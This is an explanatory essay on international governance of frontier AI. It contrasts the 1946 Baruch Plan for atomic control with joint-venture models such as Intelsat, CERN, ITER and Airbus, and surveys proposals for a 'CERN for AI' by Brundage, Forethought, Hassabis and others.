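# Intelsat, CERN, ITER and Airbus as models for international AI projects, in place of the Baruch Plan

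## What was the Baruch Plan, and how does a joint venture differ from it?

The Baruch Plan was an American proposal of June 1946 to put atomic energy under a single world authority. Bernard Baruch, a financier and the United States representative, presented it to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission ten months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. An international agency would have owned or managed all atomic work that could lead to a bomb, and would have licensed and inspected the rest. No great power could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union would not accept these terms, and both countries continued their bomb programmes.

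Artificial intelligence (AI) has brought the plan back into discussion. Some writers treat it as the closest precedent for controlling a technology that could upset the balance of power. Others propose instead that states form a joint venture to build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Their precedents are Intelsat in communications satellites, CERN in particle physics, ITER in nuclear fusion and Airbus in airliners. Baruch-style control means a compulsory international authority that owns or runs all dangerous work in a field, inspects every state and punishes violators, with no state able to veto the punishment. A joint venture is an enterprise that several states or their companies choose to fund, own and govern together, without necessarily forbidding others to do the same work.

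The atomic case is an imperfect guide to AI. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, chose to study it because great powers seriously discussed how to avoid an arms race, and influential Americans considered giving up their country's monopoly on the bomb. But private companies do most AI development, and nuclear supply chains are easier to monitor. Zaidi and Dafoe also note that more nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a state can strike back after any attack, while AI has no obvious point beyond which further advances add little.

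### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

Most of Baruch's design came from the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which five consultants to the State Department finished in March 1946. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the group, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was its leading technical expert. They reported to a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State.

*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) concluded that a treaty against the bomb would fail if it relied on inspectors while nations kept their own uranium mines and production plants. Inspectors would have to work out whether anyone was misusing a lawful plant. National rivalry would continue, and an agency that only did policing would struggle to attract scientists good enough to keep up with the people they were watching.

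The consultants therefore proposed transferring all the dangerous work from nations to an international Atomic Development Authority. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, mine and refine the ore, run the reactors and separation plants that made bomb material, and conduct all research on atomic explosives. Nations and private firms would keep the safer activities under licence: research reactors, radioactive isotopes for medicine and industry, and eventually power stations. The Authority would lease them "denatured" fuel, which people then believed could not be used in a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe note that such denaturing is not technically possible.

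Ownership was also meant to make cheating easier to spot. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other uranium mine is a violation, and nobody has to prove what its operators intend. If the Authority suspected a site that it could not normally inspect, it could take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which might then ask the government concerned to allow access.

Barnard and colleagues also planned for the possibility that the scheme would break down. They did not think the Authority could defend a plant by force against the country it stood in, and they regarded a United Nations guard as little more than a token. So they wanted to maintain a balance of power by spreading plants and stockpiles among nations. If a government seized those on its own soil, its rivals would have similar plants on theirs.

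Acheson's committee wrote in its covering letter that the plan required the United States to stop making bombs at some stage, but left the date to the American government. The United States would also disclose its secrets in stages. The committee estimated that the first disclosures might save up to a year for a country that could otherwise arm itself within five years.

### What Baruch changed

Baruch kept the proposed Authority but added powers of enforcement. In his speech of 14 June, printed as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he asked that it own or manage every atomic activity that might endanger world security, and have the power to inspect and license all others. The Authority would own the output of the plants that made fissile material, which is used in bombs. It would also have to lead the world in atomic knowledge, because otherwise it might fail to recognise misuse.

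The new element was punishment. Baruch wanted the treaty to fix penalties in advance for five offences:

- possessing or using an atomic bomb
- possessing or separating material suitable for one
- seizing the Authority's property or a plant under its licence
- interfering with its work
- running a dangerous project without its licence

Under the United Nations Charter, the Security Council could punish a state only if all five great powers agreed, so each of the five could veto its own punishment. Baruch wanted to remove that veto in atomic cases so that violators could be punished quickly. A country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

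Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would stop making atomic bombs, dispose of its stock and hand over its know-how only once the control system was working and the penalties were in place. The early steps required much more of the Soviet Union. One of the Authority's first jobs was to survey the world's uranium and thorium, which would have exposed Soviet resources while the Americans had given up very little. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because Washington could have walked away halfway through with little loss. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, made the same complaint in 1946. The Soviets had two things to bargain with, the state of their research and the size of their ore deposits, and the plan required them to reveal both before the Americans decided whether to continue.

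Accounts differ on how far Baruch departed from the consultants' proposals. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* treats enforcement as the one major change, while Zaidi and Dafoe say he also shifted mining and refining towards private industry. Baruch's speech is vague on that point. He wanted ore supplies under the Authority's "dominion" but left the form of control to depend on geology and economics.

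### The Soviet answer and the vote

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, offered a plan that reversed the order, banning the bomb first and discussing control afterward. He restated its terms two years later at the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948). Signatories would promise never to use atomic weapons, stop making and storing them, and destroy all stocks within three months of the treaty's entry into force. Within six months each would pass laws to punish offenders. The Security Council veto would stay. Only the United States had any bombs at the time, so it alone would have had to destroy its stocks.

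Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, cabled that the proposal was disingenuous and obscured the basic issue of inspection. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko told a committee at the end of July that the Security Council could impose sanctions, but that the Americans greatly exaggerated the value of inspectors.

The Soviet position moved a little during the autumn. The historian David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, describes cables in which the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, got Stalin's approval to propose permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. By December Gromyko also accepted that inspectors could make their own decisions by majority vote. That went some way towards a Mexican amendment, published by the United Nations (1946), that would have kept the veto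 out of the Authority's work, but neither side gave way on punishment.

On 30 December 1946, ten of the UN Atomic Energy Commission's twelve members voted for a report built on Baruch's principles, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, called the vote a triumph for the American plan and thought the veto over punishments was the only major point of difference. But the report went next to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The talks continued until May 1948, when the Commission's *Third Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1948) announced an impasse. Gromyko told the Council the following month that the Baruch Plan would have created an international trust under American control, with American monopolies in command. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

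There are competing explanations for the plan's failure. Baruch's critics at the time, including Acheson and Wallace, thought he had wasted the negotiation on the veto, since if a great power broke the treaty, the others could act against it, even by going to war, whatever the Security Council's rules. Another explanation is that Stalin was determined to have the bomb. He had ordered a crash programme to build it in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he would never have given it up. A Soviet diplomat also told one of Baruch's aides in October 1946 that Moscow wanted freedom from any outside control. American motives mattered too, since many officials expected their monopoly to last for years and wanted the bomb as a counterweight to Soviet troops in Europe. Zaidi and Dafoe add that inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have shown it where to strike, and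 that any order for carrying out the plan favoured one side. They judge that the failure had more than enough causes and that better diplomacy would probably not have prevented it. That seems right, because the quarrels over inspection and over who disarmed first would have remained even if Baruch had dropped the veto clause. They concede, however, that historical work on the Soviet side is thin.

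### The four ventures beside the plan

Supporters of a joint AI project cite four later organisations, all of which were actually created. Intelsat ran the first worldwide system of communications satellites. The United States and a group of mostly Western countries founded it in 1964 under an interim agreement that left the permanent terms for later. CERN is a particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Twelve European states signed its convention in 1953, and the convention came into force the next year. ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the agreement to build it in 2006, about two decades after Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev backed the idea at a summit. Airbus began in 1970 as a partnership of French and West German aircraft makers, with government funding,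 to build a large airliner. Spanish and British companies joined during the following decade.

The table compares these bodies on five features: who owns the enterprise, who may join, how votes are divided among members, whether the rules forbid the same work outside the enterprise, and how the rules are enforced. It shows each body's founding design, or the permanent design if the founders began with a provisional one.

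| Design | Owner | Who may join | Votes | Outside work | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (proposed 1946) | The Authority owns or manages dangerous plants and owns the fissile material | Every state | No voting rule for the Authority in Baruch's speech; no veto over punishment | Forbidden if dangerous, under licence if not | Inspection and penalties fixed in advance |
| Intelsat (1964) | Member states' telecommunications bodies, in proportion to investment | States in the International Telecommunication Union | Weighted by investment | Allowed, with a duty to consult on rival systems | Arbitration; suspension for non-payment |
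| CERN (1954) | The organisation, with money from member states | European founders, then states that the Council admits | One state, one vote | Allowed; CERN itself does no military work | Expulsion by the Council; disputes may go to the International Court |
| ITER (2006) | The ITER Organization, largely through parts that members supply | Seven founders, then others by unanimous consent | Unanimity on major questions, weighted votes on some others | Allowed; members keep national fusion programmes | Consultation, mediation or arbitration |
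| Airbus (1970) | Partner companies, by shareholding | Companies that the partners accept | Among the partners, by shareholding | Allowed; Boeing and others compete | Contract and company law |

Like the other four organizations in the table, the Authority in the 1946 American plan would have pooled money and talent in a shared enterprise, in addition to its policing role. It would have mined the ore, run the reactors, employed an international staff of scientists and engineers, sold by-products such as radium and vanadium, and found customers for the surplus power. Barnard and colleagues thought it might even take the form of an international corporation. Acheson's committee liked the scheme because of this operating role, and saw little hope in an agency with only police functions.

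The Baruch Plan was a universal arrangement that would have become compulsory once a state joined, while a joint venture is limited and voluntary. States would have had to ratify the Baruch treaty, and Baruch named no penalty for refusing to sign, but a government that joined could no longer have run its own dangerous plants or vetoed its own punishment. With a joint venture, a government can usually stay out, keep a national programme, or leave under agreed terms, and it can join without trusting its main rival.

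A joint venture is easier to found because it leaves outsiders free to do the same work, but it loses the means of detecting violations that the 1946 design relied on. Under the Authority's monopoly, a private uranium mine would have been proof of a violation. Members of a joint venture who found a rival's large AI data centre would learn only that the rival was building something.

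## Who has proposed a joint venture for AI, and what would it build?

Most proposals for a joint AI venture go by the name "CERN for AI", which covers several quite different projects. The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, found 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects that use it. Some proponents want a publicly funded counterweight to the commercial laboratories. Others want an international institute to test models and do safety research. In Europe the phrase often means more computing power for the region's researchers and companies. A few writers want governments and companies to build frontier AI together in a single project.

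A single project would bring the most dangerous AI work under shared management, as the Atomic Development Authority would have done for uranium. The other versions would add an institution while companies carried on as before.

### How the idea spread

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, first publicly suggested a CERN for AI at the AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva in 2017, according to GCSP, a Geneva security-policy centre. In a New York Times essay that summer, Marcus argued that university laboratories were too small for the hardest problems in AI and that companies had little commercial reason to take them on. He wanted an international effort whose results would be a public good. He said little about dangerous AI or rivalry between states.

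In 2022, Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI proposed a Multilateral AI Research Institute, which the United States would set up with other democracies. Its members would share research resources, partly to counter China's influence in the field.

In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the discussion came to focus on danger. That April, the technology investor Ian Hogarth wrote in the Financial Times about an "island", a highly secure facility cut off from outside networks, where experts would do all the work on what he called God-like AI. Governments would ban such work everywhere else, and companies could sell the results only once the researchers had shown them to be safe. The ban makes his proposal more like the Baruch Plan than a voluntary venture.

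Marcus made his own case again the same month, in a TED talk and in The Economist. Later that year he was pleased to see his ideas gaining support from Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of the neural networks behind today's AI. CLAIRE's *CERN for AI* includes in its list of press coverage a June 2023 letter to the Financial Times, under a headline dismissing the talk as "just rhetoric".

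Ho and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, separated two jobs that other writers had grouped under the CERN label. Their Frontier AI Collaborative would promote access to cutting-edge AI, while their AI Safety Project would bring leading researchers and engineers together to work on safety. They likened the Collaborative to Gavi, the alliance that supplies vaccines to poorer countries, and the Safety Project to CERN and ITER. Neither body would necessarily need to train a frontier model, because the Collaborative could license companies' existing systems and the safety researchers could study them. The two aims can conflict, because wider access gives more people the chance to misuse a system.

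Writers are still applying CERN's name to new ideas. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and a dispute followed over how the company had obtained and released it. In *A CERN for AI-assisted science?*, Koukoulopoulos (2026) called the episode a wake-up call and urged scientists to work together quickly on an institutional response.

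### What the different versions would do

A public counterweight to the leading AI companies would train its own models and offer them on terms that no company controls. *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, in Arab News, proposes an "Airbus for AI", a public-private laboratory that would produce open-source base models, which are general models that others can adapt. *CERN for AI*, from the International Center for Future Generations, proposes a European laboratory with a budget of €30–35 billion over three years. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes that a group of "bridge powers" produce frontier models together. These laboratories could make their members less dependent on foreign companies, but each would be one more competitor, starting from behind, and would give the leading companies no reason to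 slow down.

A safety laboratory would face a different problem in getting access to the models. Chatham House suggests that a CERN for AI could broker access to the leading companies' systems, so that researchers could compare the systems' safety, bias and robustness more widely than any one company could. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have promised to open their models to selected researchers, but Chatham House doubts that voluntary promises mean much without legal requirements. CERN owns the accelerators its physicists use, whereas safety researchers with no frontier model of their own would depend on the companies they were studying for access.

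The regional version is mainly about hardware. A public-private consortium already pools European supercomputers, and Bas and Acelas (2024), in *Compute for Good*, treat its "AI Factories" as a pilot for a CERN for AI. GCSP notes that the European Union's InvestAI programme and a Swiss-launched computing network, ICAIN, have also used the comparison with CERN. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* complains that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of CERN. Members of a shared computing centre need not agree on what anyone builds there, so it is easy to join but does not change competition at the frontier. ECFR's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026) nonetheless proposes a shared cluster for public-interest research as the G7's first step, from which members would gain the experience and trust to develop frontier models jointly.

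Under the single-project version, the partners would do the frontier work themselves. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, proposed centralising frontier training in one facility and putting a separate agency in charge of inspection. Only countries that made a verifiable commitment to safe computing practices could import enough chips to amass large amounts of computing power. This scheme includes inspectors and a penalty, which are much of what Baruch asked for. MAGIC, a proposed multinational consortium, would go further and hold the exclusive right to build the most advanced systems. The research group Forethought has proposed an "Intelsat for AGI", in which a US-led group of states would jointly own a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant mental work.

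The table sets some of these proposals beside a plan by Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI.

| Proposal | Main purpose | Precedent | Members | Would it build frontier models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arab News | Public counterweight | Airbus | Middle powers, with companies | It would train open-source base models |
| Ho and colleagues' AI Safety Project | Safety research | CERN and ITER | Leading researchers and engineers from many countries | Not its purpose |
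| Bas and Acelas | Regional computing power | CERN | European states and companies | Not its main purpose |
| Future of Life Institute | Single project | CERN | States, with a separate agency to inspect them | Yes, in one facility |
| Forethought | Single project | Intelsat | A US-led group of states | Yes |
| Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* | Single project | CERN | The United States and allies first, eventually every country | Yes |

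### Brundage's plan to merge the frontier projects

Brundage wants companies and countries to pool their resources in one civilian project, possibly spread over many sites, that would eventually become the world's leading AI developer. He takes from CERN the idea of countries building and managing expensive scientific equipment together. He also mentions Intelsat and ITER as possible comparisons and is not sure he will keep using the CERN name. He offers the plan as one scenario and says he is not certain it is the right one.

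He gives three reasons for merging. Superhuman AI would put everyone at risk, so everyone should share in its benefits, and its developers should answer to more than shareholders or the citizens of one country. The best security engineers and safety researchers work for many organisations, and each can now help only one project, which may not be the most advanced. Finally, a project with a long lead could stop to deal with a safety problem without being overtaken, which companies in a close race cannot do.

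Brundage would have the partners begin with secure chips and data centres, because he thinks someone would probably steal the results if they pooled their methods straight away. When he wrote, no AI data centre was both large and well protected. His target is the highest of five security levels in a framework by RAND, an American research institute, for protecting model weights. These are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them has the model.

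Several companies might share a site's power supply and guards while keeping separate chips. Each staff member might know only part of the project's methods, so that no single leaker could reveal them all. Brundage worries that dividing knowledge too much in this way would make it impossible to win outsiders' trust. The US National Security Agency could regularly attack the defences to test them. The security work would be finished when nobody could remove the model weights without a highly visible series of decisions by many people.

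The partners would next do joint safety research. Companies would try to break one another's models, which they seldom get to do before release. Outside scientists would study the inner workings of the most capable systems, either on site or through specially designed interfaces. The partners would also reconcile their published safety policies and agree on one plan for developing more powerful AI. Brundage wants a public discussion of how much risk to accept in doing so, for instance whether a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe would be acceptable to reach the next tier of capability.

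The partners would only then combine their computing power, engineers and trade secrets to take AI well beyond human intelligence. Brundage calls this the most dangerous stage. He expects the pooling to speed up progress, because no company has most of the relevant computing power and each has discovered only some of the useful methods. The partners would stop for tests at agreed milestones. He expects the resulting systems to outperform any human organisation at any well-specified task that people do on computers.

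In the last stage, distribution, the project would apply its best system to problems such as disease and give people everywhere limited remote access to it. Weaker versions could run in secure data centres around the world, and the project might publish the weights of some of them. Brundage leaves open which technology the companies could sell and which they would give away. Companies would want to know this before deciding whether to hand over their most valuable secrets.

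The step from joint safety research to joint development is bigger. Better security and safety methods would help every company, including those that planned to keep competing, and joining the early stages would not oblige anyone to merge later. Brundage expects "soft pressure" to consolidate as some teams and training methods prove better suited than others to building very powerful systems safely. But a leading company could accept the shared research and still keep its best model to itself.

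His answer is to have the partners commit gradually. One company might contribute 1% of its computing power, a second might match it, the first might then go to 3%, and so on, so that nobody takes a large commercial or military risk at once. Pledges could also take effect only when enough others had signed. Both seem sensible ways to start. Gradual commitment would work less well near the end, when the partners would have to hand over what gives them their advantage, and every partner would need a way to check what the others were holding back.

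Brundage thinks companies might join to avoid harsher regulation or nationalisation, or because the project would buy their chips and energy. Governments might join to gain access to advanced AI, to have a say in how the project developed, or to reduce the threat from a rival's military systems and the cost of competing with them. Companies would probably need special permission under antitrust law to cooperate this closely.

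### Who would control the merged project?

In Brundage's ideal version, the United States would lead from the start. Its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) would help with security. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands would join early because the chip industry depends on them, and the European Union would have some kind of partnership. He thinks the founders would soon have to address the question of China, given its strength in AI and Taiwan's importance to chip production. He sees a serious possibility that both the United States and China would take part if the founders did the security work openly and well.

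One project with the world's best AI would also be a dangerous concentration of power. Brundage proposes separating where the AI runs from who decides what happens to it. Governments and the public would help write the rules for the AI's behaviour, and the most important decisions would need approval from a wider range of people. He also warns that a member with a secret AI project could vote to delay the shared one while its own caught up. To prevent this, he suggests giving some decisions to randomly chosen people with no stake beyond humanity's future.

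He has no settled answer on military use. Members might negotiate separate arms-control agreements for weaker AI and use the project's technology to detect violations. They would still need another way to handle the military value of the frontier systems. Or the project might accept defensive military work and share the results widely, so that no region gained an advantage in attack. That would remove the civilian character that made CERN attractive as a model.

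Brundage accepts that his plan is a lot like the Baruch Plan and could fail in the same way. But his plan is narrower, since it covers only the most capable AI, and it is voluntary at first. Countries that stayed out could lawfully keep building frontier systems, and members would monitor them with the methods governments already use, including espionage.

Several of these choices could be made differently, and the result would still be a CERN for AI. For example, the founders could build a new laboratory or start from existing companies, and the project could replace private development or work alongside it. *A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025), written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, examines how such an institution could be designed. Brundage blames the idea's weak support more on the lack of a detailed plan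 than on hostility from industry.

### Hassabis at Davos

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, also supports the idea. At the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him whether he would advocate a pause in building bigger models, to give regulation and society time to catch up, if all the other large AI companies were willing. "I think so," he replied, according to both Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?* and Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*.

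In the rest of his answer, which Nonzero quotes, Hassabis said he had always hoped that researchers would collaborate as AGI came near, and that he sometimes talked of an "international CERN equivalent for AI". The world's best minds would take the final steps together in a rigorous scientific way, and philosophers, social scientists and economists would help decide what people wanted from the technology. This single project would build the frontier system, though Hassabis did not describe its ownership or voting rules.

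He also said that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be no use unless the whole world agreed on at least some minimum standards. Robert Wright, who writes Nonzero, thinks a conditional yes is fairly easy to give when nobody expects the other companies to agree soon, though he credits Hassabis with a long-standing interest in international cooperation.

Hassabis expressed a similar view in a session with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he thought a "slightly slower pace" might be good and called for international cooperation on issues such as minimum safety standards. Amodei also wished for more time, but he said that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and that an enforceable agreement for both sides to slow down would be very hard to reach. He preferred ending sales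 of advanced chips to China, so that the pace would be up to companies that he thought could reach an agreement. The session's chair, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, said that a CERN-like organisation was "a million years" from the real world.

Amodei's objection to a pause also applies to Brundage's plan. A shared laboratory can slow down safely only if its main rivals have joined, it is far enough ahead of them, or its members can check that the rivals have slowed down too.

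By July Hassabis was campaigning for something more modest, an AI standards body (Deutscher, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*). A month later, Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI's top table* (2026) reported that he had moved away from the day-to-day running of Google DeepMind and was pressing for independent oversight of the most powerful models, an idea he had discussed with the leaders of other AI laboratories. The companies could accept such oversight and still compete to build AGI separately.

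## Why do these writers choose joint ventures over Baruch-style control?

Few supporters of a joint venture argue against the Baruch Plan. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) makes the fullest case for following one of the four precedents, and its main text never mentions the plan. It compares Intelsat with CERN and the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Forethought thinks people will use AGI mainly for commercial purposes, so it considers a commercial satellite network a useful addition to a military precedent and a scientific one. The paper does not claim that Intelsat is clearly the better model, or that states should build AGI together at all.

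A later note, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), comes closer to a comparison. It weighs a coalition of democracies, including the United States, against an American government project, regulated private companies and a global project led by the United Nations, which is the nearest of these to what Baruch wanted. Forethought thinks a coalition would be more feasible than the UN project, make fewer concessions to authoritarian countries and be less exposed to deadlock in the Security Council. But it would be less legitimate and less likely to include China, which could lead to racing or conflict.

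Writers who do draw lessons from Baruch's failure have reached other conclusions. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that a monopoly on a dangerous technology may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. This supports narrower rules, and the post does not propose a joint venture. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, blames the plan's failure on countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty, and calls for AI agreements that make giving it up easier.

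The case for a joint venture therefore rests mostly on the advantages its supporters claim for it. Some of these are advantages over a purely national project, so they give little reason to prefer a joint venture to the Baruch Plan.

### What the failure of 1946 shows

Forethought calls Intelsat a "proof of concept". Governments set up a multilateral project for a commercially and strategically important technology, and it broadly achieved what they wanted. The Baruch Plan never came into force, so it has no such record.

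But Intelsat's founders wanted a satellite network and could build one without Soviet consent, while the Baruch Plan could work only if the Soviet Union gave up a weapons programme and admitted inspectors. Intelsat's success is good evidence that allies can build something valuable together, but much weaker evidence that a joint venture could restrain a rival.

The Baruch Plan's failure in 1946 is also limited evidence. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that it is a single case and that one large shock to the decision-makers could have changed the result. They advise studying how people reached their decisions instead of treating the failure itself as the main evidence.

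The history of the Baruch Plan gives some encouragement to radical ideas. Proposals for international control of the bomb became official American policy even though they would have bound states much more tightly than the UN Charter did. No other weapon of the 1940s attracted similar diplomatic proposals. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the policy's adoption to public fear of the bomb, the experience of the war, growing American influence and support from atomic scientists.

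Getting the Soviet Union to agree was another matter. The changes that Zaidi and Dafoe think might have produced a deal are all large ones:

- a Soviet Union willing to accept junior status, perhaps after Stalin's death in 1945
- less conflict between the two countries over Europe and Asia
- rough parity in both nuclear and conventional forces
- leaders who worried far more about a long arms race
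- a successful American strike on the Soviet programme, or some other way of stopping it by force

Even a signed agreement might soon have collapsed, because monitoring was difficult and politics was changing quickly.

Leaders in 1946 had seen atomic bombs destroy two cities, but governments may have to act on AI without a comparable warning. However, Zaidi and Dafoe judged in 2021 that the great powers knew more about one another than they had in 1946 and that their relations were less zero-sum.

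The 1946 case supports the fairly narrow conclusion that rivals who distrust each other find it very hard to agree on compulsory control, especially when one is ahead. This counts against a Baruch Plan for AI today, and also against any joint venture that needs both the United States and China.

### Starting with a few states

A joint venture can avoid this difficulty by leaving the rival out. The United States kept the Intelsat talks away from the UN, partly because it feared that Moscow would delay them, and negotiated with a small group of allies. Forethought thinks a small group would suit AGI too, because its members could agree faster, run the project more easily and face fewer legal limits on sharing sensitive technology. Waiting for every great power could take a long time. Trump, Putin and Xi held a nuclear summit on 19 November 2026, but it brought no immediate breakthrough, according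 to *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal* (Lotz, 2026).

Working only with allies has its own risks. Britain was a junior partner in the Manhattan Project, and Klaus Fuchs, one of the scientists it sent, passed information to the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe also describe how the United States offended Britain and especially France in late 1945 by bargaining directly with Moscow. Governments outside a small founding group might react the same way.

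The bigger drawback is that the excluded rival keeps developing AI. Forethought concedes that including China and other competitors could reduce racing and the risk of war. The founders would move faster without China, but it is the country whose restraint they would most need.

### What members gain, and who controls the project

A joint venture offers its members things they lack, whereas the Baruch Plan mostly required sacrifices. According to Forethought, allies would get access to the most advanced AI and a say in its development, while the United States would get foreign talent and money. In Forethought's 2026 note, the United States would also get priority access to advanced chips. Countries outside the project would receive equity and cheap, restricted access to its AI, as long as they stopped training frontier models.

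The 1946 Baruch Plan also had some benefits to share, so the more important difference is that a joint venture would let the leading country keep its lead. Forethought argues that any feasible arrangement has to be desirable to the United States, and that weighted voting can give it primary control while leaving allies some influence.

American control would make it harder to persuade a rival to join. In 1946 the physicist D.V. Skobel'tsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation, predicted that any international control body would probably be American in practice. Zaidi and Dafoe cite this as one of Moscow's reasons for distrusting international control. China could correctly say the same of an AGI project in which the United States held most of the votes.

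Allies might resist too. The United States had a long technical lead in communications satellites, and European governments realised they could not build a rival system. For AI, however, the United States relies on TSMC in Taiwan for chips and on ASML in the Netherlands for the machines that make them, as Forethought notes. This dependence gives both sides more reason to cooperate, but it also lets allies hold out for better terms.

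Some of the pressure to join would come from threats. The Forethought note suggests that countries in the chip supply chain could refuse to supply the United States, or could supply China instead. Others might close their markets to American AI, or even threaten cyberattacks and strikes on data centres. Forethought admits that many of these actions are very unlikely now, but expects governments to behave differently if they believe superintelligence is close and that they could lose all power by being left out.

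The same note also proposes that members ban all frontier training outside the project and that countries refusing to stop it lose AI-related trade, which most people would associate with Baruch. Forethought thinks most of the gains come from combining a monopoly on AGI with limits on the leading country's ability to become a dictatorship. A monopoly would also give the project the freedom to pause that Brundage wants. Forethought's design has the ownership and voting structure of a joint venture, but its safety case depends on preventing frontier training elsewhere.

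### Legitimacy and the promise of better terms

Forethought expects other nations to see AGI development as more legitimate if several governments oversee it. This is a good argument against the United States acting alone but a weak one against Baruch-style control, because the plan's Atomic Development Authority would have been open to every state. Forethought accepts that its nine proposed founders would be unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but defends the arrangement as possibly the only feasible way to get meaningful international governance of AGI.

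Founders can also start with imperfect terms and improve them later, as Intelsat's members did through their interim agreement. This worked partly because everyone expected the American lead to shrink. The Europeans accepted a weak position in 1964 because they expected to have a stronger one when negotiations over the permanent agreement began.

AGI could instead widen the American lead, which Forethought acknowledges may make the United States less willing to trade later influence for early control. The deadline for permanent arrangements in Forethought's 2026 draft treaty is 2045 or five years after AGI is developed, whichever comes sooner, and by then the partners might have little left to bargain with.

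The Soviet Union had a similar worry about Baruch's promise that the Americans would disarm at the end of the process. In its first detailed attack on the plan, described by Zaidi and Dafoe, *Pravda* asked why the United States could keep making bombs through most of the earlier stages. Allies would have less reason to be suspicious, but they would still be relying on the strongest member to give up power after it had become stronger.

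### The case for a Baruch Plan for AI

The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI still takes the 1946 proposal as its model. In *As States Charge Towards Superintelligence*, its founder, Rufo Guerreschi, describes the AI race as a contest between two groups of states led by the United States and China, with companies in a secondary role. He thinks the head of a national security agency on either side would press ahead despite the risk of losing control of the technology, fearing that the other side would otherwise gain a large military advantage. He therefore concludes that safety requires all or nearly all of the most powerful nations to take part.

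If he is right, a voluntary club would leave the most dangerous work outside it, and its members would have to either fall behind or abandon their own limits.

Guerreschi would begin with as few as seven countries. He thinks the Baruch Plan failed because it had to satisfy every country with a veto from the outset. He prefers the way the American states made their constitution, when a few states met in 1786 and started a process that ended with all thirteen ratifying. His proposed assembly for AI would at first give more votes to richer, more populous and more powerful countries. Neither China nor the United States could join without the other.

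His scheme also includes a joint venture. The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's *Global Public Benefit AI Lab* describes a laboratory that states and AI companies would run as a consortium, with at least $15 billion of initial funding. The lab would be one of three agencies in an organisation that would also ban unsafe AI. The initiative names ITER and CERN as models but considers the Baruch Plan the most appropriate inspiration. Shared ownership and compulsory control can be combined, as they were in the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

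The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's plan is weakest before the superpowers join. The initiative claims that the Baruch Plan came close to achieving its goals, which is hard to reconcile with what Zaidi and Dafoe found. A new assembly would not remove the distrust over inspection, and if the United States and China can enter only together, either can keep the other out by refusing. Meanwhile, the laboratory would have to compete with both. The initiative expects its funding needs to grow five- to tenfold each year, and Guerreschi wants a research programme on superintelligence in case the laboratory has to build it before someone else does. Until both superpowers joined, this would be another voluntary group, and dangerous work would continue outside it.

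### Would Washington treat a joint venture as regulation?

Both approaches need American support, and in late 2026 the US government is hostile to international rules on AI. President Trump told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI", meaning superintelligence. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg story, also quotes him as saying the technology's "bad elements" need careful management.

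News organisations disagree about one word of the speech. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) has "robust" and cites White House pool reports. Anadolu's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) has "globalist" in the same sentence, as does Kommersant's *Трамп пообещал заблокировать любое «глобалистское регулирование» ИИ* (2026), which cites CBS News. Opposition to "robust" regulation would include strict American laws, while "globalist" points to international bodies. IANS adds that the pool's excerpts did not identify any particular rule.

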